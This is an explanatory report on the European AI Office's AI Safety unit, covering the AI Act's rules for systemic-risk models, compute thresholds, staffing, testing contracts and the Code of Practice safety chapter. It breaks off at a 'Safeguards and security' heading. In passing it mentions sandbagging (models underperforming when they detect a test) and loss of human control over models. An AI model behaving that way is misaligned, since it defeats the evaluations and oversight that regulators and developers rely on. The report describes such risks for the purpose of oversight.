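# The European AI Office's AI Safety Unit and the Oversight of Systemic Risk

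## What is the AI Safety unit, and what is it responsible for?

The AI Safety unit of the European AI Office deals with large-scale risks from the most capable AI models. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, and supervises the companies that build general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. It does this under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The unit needs to understand those risks and how to measure them well enough for the Commission to judge whether a developer has done this properly.

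### An office inside the Commission

The Commission set up the Office before the EU's legislators had completed the AI Act, so that preparations could start early. Its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect on 21 February 2024. The Office is part of the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT), the Commission's digital department, and is not an independent agency. It follows DG CNECT's annual management plan. Under the decision, its officials were to come from existing DG CNECT staff, and its operating money from the AI part of the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology.

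The Act keeps this arrangement. artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated *Article 55* reproduces the definition, which describes the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office in the Act as a reference to the Commission. A demand for documents or a fine from "the AI Office" is therefore legally an act of the Commission, and the AI Safety unit has no powers of its own. National authorities have no parallel powers over general-purpose models. If they need a developer's technical documentation for supervision, they ask the Office to request it for them, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these models explains.

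The Commission announced the Office's internal structure on 29 May 2024, and Eunews (2024) reported that it would start work on 16 June. There were five units then. By May 2026 the European Commission's *European AI Office* page listed six:

- Excellence in AI and Robotics
- Regulation and Compliance
- AI Safety
- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination
- AI for Societal Good
- AI in Health and Life Science (the newcomer)

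The AI Office has six units, a Lead Scientific Adviser and an adviser for international affairs. Only two units, the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit, mainly police the industry. The others mostly fund research, encourage companies to adopt AI or find public uses for it, so the office both promotes and supervises AI.

### The unit's tasks

As EUbusiness reported in *EU's new AI Office to act as global standard-setter in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Commission asked the AI Safety unit to identify the systemic risks of very capable general-purpose models and possible ways to mitigate them, and to develop approaches to evaluation and testing. In practice, this means asking, for example, whether a model could help an attacker break into a power grid, what safeguard would stop it, and what test would reveal the problem before release.

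The founding decision assigns matching tasks to the Office as a whole and does not divide them among units. One is to develop tools, methods and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models, especially very large ones. Another is to watch for unforeseen risks and respond to alerts from the Scientific Panel, the 60 independent experts who advise the Office.

A separate unit, Regulation and Compliance, coordinates the uniform application of the Act across the EU, contributes to investigations of possible infringements and administers sanctions. On paper, the AI Safety unit assesses how dangerous a model is and how well that danger can be judged, while Regulation and Compliance handles the legal case against a provider (the company or body that develops a model and places it on the market).

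The division of work between the units is probably less clean in practice. The Act requires providers to test their models with tools "reflecting the state of the art", so deciding whether a provider has broken that rule requires deciding what the state of the art is. A recruitment listing, 80,000 Hours' *European Union, AI Office*, describes the AI Safety unit as implementing and enforcing the Act's whole section on general-purpose AI, which is much broader than the 2024 remit. The listing counts five units, so it probably predates the sixth, and a job advertisement is weak evidence of who has formal responsibility. But its description fits the way enforcement would have to work, with safety specialists taking part in investigations. Either way, the Commission makes the decisions, and the founding decision gives the Office the task of "assisting in the preparation of decisions of the Commission".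 Public documents usually credit an action to the Commission or the Office, so outsiders have to guess which unit did the work.

### Which models count

Two definitions in the AI Act set the unit's remit. A general-purpose AI model is one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems and applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The European Commission's FAQ narrows this exclusion by treating internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the Union.

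A systemic risk is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model. A biased hiring tool can do real damage without posing a systemic risk in this sense, since a far weaker model could do the same damage. The Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (August 2026) gives as examples cyberattacks, incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, loss of human control over AI, harmful manipulation,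 and dangers to fundamental rights.

Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses the amount of computation that went into training instead. The Act counts floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as having high-impact capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. The Commission's indicator for a general-purpose model of any kind is 10²³ operations, a hundred times less, together with the ability to generate language, images or video.

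Anyone who knows the size of a language model and of its training data can check roughly where it falls. The usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards costs about four operations more. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives:

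6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

The model is at 3.6 times the threshold, and the presumption applies. A model with 70 billion parameters and the same training data comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ and stays under the line, which at this amount of data falls at about 110 billion parameters. (Some models use only part of their network for each token. For those, the parameters in use are the ones to count.)

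Training compute is a rough proxy for a model's capabilities. Better training methods let a smaller run match an older, larger one, and a model that was among the best when it crossed the 10²⁵ threshold can be mediocre two years later. The Act partly allows for this by requiring the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary and letting it designate individual models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

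### Notifying, designating and contesting

Under *Article 52* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of when its model crosses the threshold or when it becomes known that it will. Companies plan the computing budget of a large training run in advance, so the notification can fall due well before the model is finished. If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that no provider has reported, it can designate the model as having systemic risk.

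The provider may attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size, for example because it lags well behind the most advanced models. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the extra duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the day the model crossed the threshold. A company that put off its risk assessment while waiting for an answer could therefore have been in breach throughout.

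The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the number of users. A provider can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after the designation, and must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

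### The four duties and their dates

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, respect copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

1. Model evaluation: the provider must test the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour.
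2. Risk assessment and mitigation: it must look for systemic risks at EU level that could arise from the model's development, release or use, trace their sources and reduce them.
3. Incident reporting: it must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay".
4. Cybersecurity: it must give both the model and the physical infrastructure behind it an adequate level of protection, for instance against thieves who want to copy the model.

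Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the general duties, but not if they have systemic risk. Companies that adapt someone else's model mostly avoid a provider's duties, because under the Commission's guidelines they become providers themselves only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, that threshold would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is an enormous amount of fine-tuning.

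The article relies mostly on general terms like "adequate" and "state of the art", with no numbers or list of required tests. Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025. Those that prefer their own methods must convince the Commission that these are adequate. The AI Safety unit's expertise in risks and testing would be most useful in assessing those methods.

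All these duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year, the Commission could not enforce them with fines, and it promised to treat providers that followed the Code as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, which is a long time given that companies replace their leading models within months.

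### AI systems after the Digital Omnibus

The duties above concern models. The Act uses "AI system" to mean something closer to the finished product, such as a chatbot or coding assistant built around a model. National authorities supervise most systems, but from the start the Office had a role where one provider had developed both the system and its underlying model.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, enlarged that role. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its new rules on the Office's competence began to apply on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. They give the Office exclusive competence over AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the model. This competence also covers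 systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever developed the model.

| AI system | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| A chatbot from the company that trained the model, or from a sister company | AI Office |
| A system built into a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| A system that runs on an unrelated company's model | National authority |
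| A system tied to products under EU safety law, such as medical devices or machinery, even if its provider also made the model | National authority |
| A system for critical infrastructure or the courts, even if its provider also made the model | National authority |
| A system that an EU institution uses | European Data Protection Supervisor |

National authorities also retain oversight of certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide, and of nearly all users. A business that deploys an AI company's chatbot answers to its national authority for how it uses the product, unless the business and the AI company belong to the same group.

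The Office now has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it has taken over, including inspections and fines. Providers of high-risk systems among them report serious incidents directly to the Office. A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the Office to look into it, and the Office has four months to reply that it will act or explain why not. The Omnibus gives this work to the Office as a whole and assigns none of it to the AI Safety unit, whose published remit still concerns models. But the extra work will compete for the same budget. Parliament and Council added a clause entitling the Office to "adequate resources" for enforcement, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the funding still has to be agreed in the EU's ordinary budget negotiations.

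## Who leads and staffs the unit, and who can test models for it?

The AI Safety unit had no head when the AI Office opened on 16 June 2024, and it went without one for eighteen months. The Commission had already chosen Lucilla Sioli, until then its director for AI and digital industry, to run the Office as a whole (Euronews, 2024). The other four units had heads. According to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024), only the head of AI Safety and the chief scientific adviser were still to be named, and the Commission expected to announce both in the summer at the earliest.

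### The head and the first specialists

On 13 June 2024, Table.Media (2024) relayed a report by the news service Contexte that Dragoș Tudorache would take over the unit, but the appointment never happened. Tudorache was one of the two members who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, and he had argued hard for a European AI agency or office. On 19 December 2025, Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported that the post would go to Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy. No change has come to light since, so Delescluse presumably still heads the unit as of early December 2026.

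The vacancy spanned the drafting of the Code of Practice and the first months of the Act's duties for model providers, but the unit had specialists by then. Its first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, according to Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. Brauner and Grosse-Holz were still publishing research as AI Office staff in February 2026. At least two people left the Office for AISI in 2025.

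### The Lead Scientific Adviser

The adviser's post stayed empty even longer. According to the job description quoted by Euronews (2025), the adviser would be in charge of the Office's scientific approach to general-purpose AI, focusing on testing and evaluating models "in close collaboration with the 'Safety Unit'".

The Commission first looked for a lead scientific adviser among its own officials, as MLex reported in *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, objected that few officials would have the credentials and that the choice would affect later hiring, because good scientists want to work under a good scientist. The Commission then advertised the job publicly, with a deadline in December 2024. On 3 August 2026, the day after its enforcement powers began,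 it announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford. The post had been empty for more than two years.

Abate works on the verification and control of stochastic systems, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. Verification means proving mathematically that a system stays within set limits, and a stochastic system is one whose behaviour is partly random, such as a self-driving car in traffic. Nobody can yet give such guarantees for a large language model. The Office relies on much looser tests, but Abate's expertise should at least make him reluctant to accept weak ones.

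### Headcounts

Published figures for the unit's staff differ slightly. Before the enforcement powers began, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, told Parliament that the unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Her reply was reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. On 28 July 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the number at 36. Two days later, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gave a third figure, from a Commission official. The only figures for earlier dates are totals for the whole Office, from Transformer and from an opinion piece by Voss, a German member of the European Parliament.

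| Date | Whole Office | AI Safety | Regulation and Compliance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about 85 | – | – | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | – | – | Transformer |
| Before August 2026 | more than 140 | over 40 | – | Virkkunen, in Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July 2026 | – | 36 | – | Stan |
| 30 July 2026 | 145 | 38 | 34 | Commission official, in Soares |

The official's figures are the most useful because they cover both enforcement units on one date. The differences may come from departures or from different rules about who counts as staff, for example whether to include trainees and national experts on loan. Either way, about a quarter of the Office worked on AI safety when enforcement began.

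The Office has grown more slowly than planned. In May 2024 the Commission intended it to have 140 people, and the Office took about two years to reach that number. In autumn 2025 it wanted to add another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to at least 160. Ten months later it had added 20 at most.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office in the EU's 2027 budget, to "efficiently exercise the new enforcement tasks". Parliament and the member states still have to agree to that budget. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported an earlier plan for 53 people, including some to run a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies try out AI systems under supervision.

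The European Commission has started recruiting before the money is available. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications until 8 September 2026 for about 40 contract posts during 2027, mainly in AI Safety and in Regulation and Compliance. These are probably the same posts as the 38 in the budget proposal, since the call depends on the same budget. The Commission wants people who can attack models to find their weaknesses, study their inner workings, protect them from theft or forecast their capabilities, as well as lawyers, paralegals and project managers. Recruits may join "multidisciplinary case teams" that investigate infringements, and the call does not specify which of the two units they will join. This supports the suspicion that safety specialists and lawyers work on the same cases, even if the organisation chart implies otherwise.

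### Obstacles to hiring

Pay is the obvious problem. Transformer found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. EU staff pay little tax, so these salaries compare well with those at a university or a national ministry, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the Commission's fixed pay scales leave it little room to compete for candidates. AISI, by contrast, can pay more than normal civil service rates.

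The hiring procedure also deters applicants. In the 2026 call, they register in the database of the EU's personnel selection office and fill in a separate form. The Commission keeps the forms and searches them whenever a post opens. It may then invite the best matches to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both, but passing the test does not guarantee a job. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on the risks of new technologies, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited.

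They are waiting for a one-year contract, renewable up to a total of six years. An engineer who leaves a permanent job in Paris or Zurich for this takes a real risk. The six-year limit also means the Office will lose its contract specialists at about the time they know the work best.

Commission staff must be EU citizens, whereas AISI accepts almost all nationalities for many of its technical jobs. The 2026 call also asks for satisfactory knowledge of a second EU language. Baneth suspects there is also an unwritten wish for balance among the 27 member states. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, pointed out that the pool of European AI talent is very small and that people in it tend to prefer the United States, London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels.

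### Is the unit too small?

In December 2024, Voss was already calling for more than 200 people to implement the Act, when by his count about 30 were doing so. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a more recent estimate by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. At the end of July 2026, the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit had 72 people between them, or 45 per cent of that minimum. With 38 more they would have 110. Both totals overstate the staff available to supervise general-purpose models, because Regulation and Compliance handles the whole AI Act.

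The AI Safety unit is also commonly compared with AISI, which had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. Virkkunen's reply suggests that most of the unit's 38 people are technical, so it would have between 20 and 38 technical staff. If so, AISI had roughly 2.4 to 4.5 times as many a year earlier. AISI also started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office, according to figures Transformer took from the Center for Future Generations.

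AISI has no AI law to enforce, so its specialists can work on research and testing full time, while the Brussels specialists spend some of their hours on case files. The gap in testing capacity is therefore wider than the gap in headcount. However, the AI Act makes the companies do most of the testing and document it, and the Commission can demand the results. Checking an evaluation takes fewer people than running one, provided that the checkers are good enough to notice what is missing.

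Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement, so they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. If there were eight such providers, the unit would have fewer than five of its 38 people for each, before subtracting managers and those who develop methods. That seems enough to read a company's safety documents closely and ask hard questions about them, but it is much too few to test every leading model independently for every kind of systemic risk.

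The Commission has answered such criticism by pointing to the unit's expertise, outside help and new powers. After revelations about Mythos, an advanced model from the American company Anthropic, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen replied by citing the staff figures above and the support of the EU's cybersecurity agency, and noted that requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models would become mandatory in August. This does not settle whether 40 people are enough, and the request for 38 more suggests that the Commission thinks they are not. Complaints have continued since enforcement began. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism in October of both the pace and the resourcing of enforcement.

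### The testing contracts

The Office has bought some of the capacity it lacks. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, a 2025 call for tenders, divides the work into six contracts, or lots. They were worth €9.08 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a forum post encouraging safety organisations to bid, gives rounded amounts for the first four lots, which leaves about €2.3 million for the last two combined.

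| Lot | Subject | Value | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million | – |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | – |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI, as subcontractor for red-teaming |
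| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | about €2.3 million with lot 6 | Technopolis Group with TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford |
| 6 | Software and methods for testing AI agents | see lot 5 | – |

Two lead contractors have announced their selection. FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes three years of work on the first lot. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) reports that the consultancy held its first project meeting in January 2026 and will continue until the end of 2028. It is harder to establish who leads the other four lots.

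The five lots on specific risks follow roughly the same plan. The contractor holds workshops with the Office to work out how a model could contribute to a disaster. For a biological attack, they might list the steps from choosing a pathogen to releasing it and ask where a model's help would matter most. The workshops produce scenarios and thresholds for when a model's abilities become a serious concern. The contractor then builds tests for those abilities, fits existing public tests into the same framework, and writes a standard procedure and a reporting template.

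The Office can also order more elaborate work when needed, including red-teaming (adversarial testing, which the Act also requires of providers) and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. If 10 per cent of novices can plan a certain laboratory procedure with only a search engine and 30 per cent can with the model, the model's uplift is 20 percentage points. The Office should be able to judge from the thresholds whether that is alarming.

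The Commission will keep the new tests private. A company that knows the questions can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes the score a poor measure of the danger. Its own tests would also make the Office less dependent on the companies' judgment. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that access to models is not enough as long as providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Lena would have them disclose those decisions under a public taxonomy. The same article notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. That would bring supervisors closer to the decisions, but the Office does not have the staff for it.

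The contracts are small for what they cover. €1.8 million over three years is €600,000 a year, and six organisations share the money for CBRN risks. The specialists are also in demand elsewhere. SecureBio (2026) describes its share of the work as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Christoph calls the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models even thinner than the unit.

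The Office also has a Network of Evaluators. In a July 2025 talk, *EU Policy for General Purpose AI under the AI Act*, Sioli presented it as a way to advance the science of evaluation. Little about its members or output seems to be public. The network is separate from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and others are developing shared approaches to testing.

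### ENISA and access to Mythos

The partner Virkkunen named in the reply to Müller is ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic had voluntarily offered ENISA, not the AI Safety unit, access to Mythos before the Commission could compel access. Virkkunen described ENISA as supporting DG CNECT and its cybersecurity unit, so any benefit to the AI Safety unit may be indirect. The reply does not establish that ENISA had tested the model, or that the AI Safety unit would see any results.

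### The Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel gives the Office access to people it could not easily hire. The Commission appointed its 60 experts in June 2026 for renewable 24-month terms. Most of them work at universities, but they serve on the panel in a personal capacity and sign confidentiality declarations. No country may have more than three nationals on the panel. Members need not be EU citizens, and 13 of the 60 are not. They include the Canadian deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the American policy researcher Miles Brundage, neither of whom could apply for the contract posts. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair.

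In early November 2026, the European Commission's list of panel members still included Abate. Either the list was out of date, or the Office's scientific adviser also sat on the panel that is meant to advise the Office independently. The second would be awkward, because the panel may have to tell the Office that it has overlooked a danger.

Its formal means of doing so is the qualified alert. The panel can issue one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. An alert can lead the Commission to designate the model as having systemic risk or to evaluate it, and the Commission can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation. The Commission's accounts of the panel's meetings in 2026 mention no alert so far.

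The panel held its first meeting in the summer and a special one on 9 October about models escaping human control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI that improves itself. It has since contributed questions to the Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes a session on 23 November, nearly four months into enforcement, at which the panel was still discussing how to define its first work in five areas: evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and sociotechnical risks, CBRN risks, and loss of control. These areas largely match the subjects of the testing contracts.

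### Published methods

The most substantial work on evaluation that the Office's staff have published is an article in *Science* on how much testing is reasonable. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) summarises it. Nine members of the AI Office, including Brauner and Grosse-Holz, wrote the article with two colleagues from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. They wrote it in a personal capacity, so it does not bind the Commission.

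The article applies proportionality, a principle of EU law under which public measures must not burden people more than their purpose justifies. The authors turn its three steps into criteria for a test:

1. Suitability: does the test provide enough information about a specific risk?
2. Necessity: is there a less intrusive or cheaper test that would provide about as much?
3. Balancing: is the information worth the burden?

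A written virology exam and a months-long laboratory study with volunteers can both test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. If the study provides about as much information as the exam, it fails at the second step. If it provides far more, it passes, and the next question is whether the extra information justifies the time and money. To make such comparisons possible, the paper calls for researchers who develop tests to document how informative and how burdensome each one is.

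A company that objects to a demanding evaluation by the Commission would probably make similar arguments, so it helps that the unit has already considered them. The article discusses how to choose tests, but it reports no findings about any company's model. The Office does not appear to have published results from testing a named model, and because the contractors' new tests are private, outsiders may have little chance to check such results once they are published.

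## What does the Code of Practice require, and what is the unit's part in it?

Most of what the AI Safety unit can learn about a model comes from the company that built it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out what that company should investigate, write down and send to the AI Office. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose model, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), counted 40 measures in the Code, 32 of which are in the Safety and Security chapter.

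### Who wrote it

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to write the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. It also ran the consultations and gave legal advice. By the European Commission's count, more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society and national governments made over 1,600 written submissions. Drafts came out in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Model providers had better access than anyone else, because the Commission invited them to separate workshops with the chairs during each round. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, two months after the Act's deadline.

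Nine of the thirteen experts were responsible for the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its lead authors were Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna; Yoshua Bengio, who now sits on the Scientific Panel; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

It is hard to tell how much the AI Safety unit contributed, though its specialists probably advised the chairs. In their publication-day statement, which appears with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the nine experts mentioned the unit by name and called for it to grow to 100 staff. They had written the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under it, and they warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years.

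The Office now receives the documents that the chapter requires. It must review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. It also chairs the Signatory Taskforce, where companies that have signed the Code discuss how to apply it. The unit probably handles the safety side of this work.

### Signing and refusing

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code. Providers that don't sign have the same duties under Article 55 and must show in some other way that they fulfil them.

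According to the chapter's opening page, following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, therefore overstates the benefit when it describes it as a presumption of conformity. The Commission could in theory find that a company had followed every measure and still broken the law, although this would be awkward because the Commission has endorsed the Code.

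The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model with systemic risk, so the Safety and Security chapter does not affect them yet. xAI signed only that chapter and must show separately that it complies on transparency and copyright. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed by December 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

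Meta refused to sign the Code, and Soares reported that it still had not signed when enforcement was about to begin. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The Commission says the Code adds no obligations. Kaplan has a point about the detail, since the Act never mentions risk tiers or a suitable number of days for testing. But refusing to sign does little to resolve the legal uncertainty, because it leaves a company with the Act's vaguer wording and having to argue with the Commission about what "state of the art" means.

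### The safety framework

Suppose a company has signed the Code and is training the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation, its first above the threshold. It notifies the Commission on 1 February 2027 and plans to release the model on 1 June. (The dates and test results in this example are invented.)

The company first needs a Safety and Security Framework, a document describing how it will assess and reduce systemic risks across all its models. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of the notification, in this case by 1 March, and at least two weeks before release. It must then send the Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The Office would have the framework about twelve weeks before release, which is probably its best chance to object to the company's methods. It would have much less time if the company notified it late.

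The framework must explain when the company will run quick tests during training, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, what safeguards each level of risk requires, and who is responsible. The company has to reassess the framework at least once a year and record every change.

It must also contain forecasts. If a company's existing models have reached the second of four risk tiers for cyber offence, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds that tier. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Companies can draw on joint forecasts, but each must explain its assumptions. The Signatory Taskforce discussed these forecasts at its meeting on 27 March 2026. Such forecasts could give the Office months of warning before a more dangerous model arrives. However, the chapter treats information about future developments as subject to change,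 so a company that forecasts badly is unlikely to face consequences.

### Identifying the risks

Every provider under the chapter must assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, makes the attack worse, or contributes to an accident.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
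- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding vulnerabilities automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also consider other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and decide which are systemic. The chapter's examples include major accidents, loss of privacy, child sexual abuse material and concentration of power.

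Lawmakers objected to this division in their March *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), arguing that the draft confused the criteria for choosing which models to regulate with the risks those models pose. They urged the Commission to reject any Code that failed to protect health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. The final text still gives providers more discretion over risks outside the four. The company in the example could analyse discrimination, conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of it, and stop there, which it could not do with biological weapons.

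### Testing the model

For each systemic risk, the company develops scenarios of how the harm could happen, gathers outside information, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate".

The tests must be at least state of the art and include open-ended exploration as well as fixed questions. Testers must bring out the model's full abilities by matching the skill of the attackers in the scenario and giving the model the tools it will have in real products, such as web browsing or code execution. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability because it detects a test. The European Commission refers to these rules in its preliminary guidance on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

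Independent outside evaluators must also test the model. The company can skip this for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. It must show, among other things, that the new model scores at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks. A model released before the Code's publication can serve as the reference even if it never went through the chapter's full assessment, as long as the company knows it well enough and has no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable. This exemption saves work on minor releases, but it could also let a company skip outside testing of a new model by comparing it with an old, lightly tested one.

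The company can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its decision. The chapter suggests a public call lasting 20 business days, and at least another 20 for most evaluations. For a release on 1 June, the call should therefore open by about 6 April. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so companies may use this exception often.

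### Risk tiers and the decision to release

For each of the four mandatory risks, the company must set measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing for a safety margin.

Suppose its second tier for biological risk begins when the model raises novices' success rate at planning a dangerous laboratory procedure by 15 percentage points. In a study, the rate rises by 12 points. The company adds a margin of 5 points because its testers may have missed some of the model's abilities:

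12 + 5 = 17 > 15

The company therefore treats the model as having reached the second tier. Its framework requires stronger safeguards at that tier, so it cannot release the model yet.

The chapter requires an "appropriate" margin and a written justification, but it doesn't prescribe the 15-point boundary or the 5-point margin. With a margin of 2 points, the total would have been 14 and the model would have stayed in the first tier. A boundary at 20 points would also have kept it there.

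### Safeguards and security

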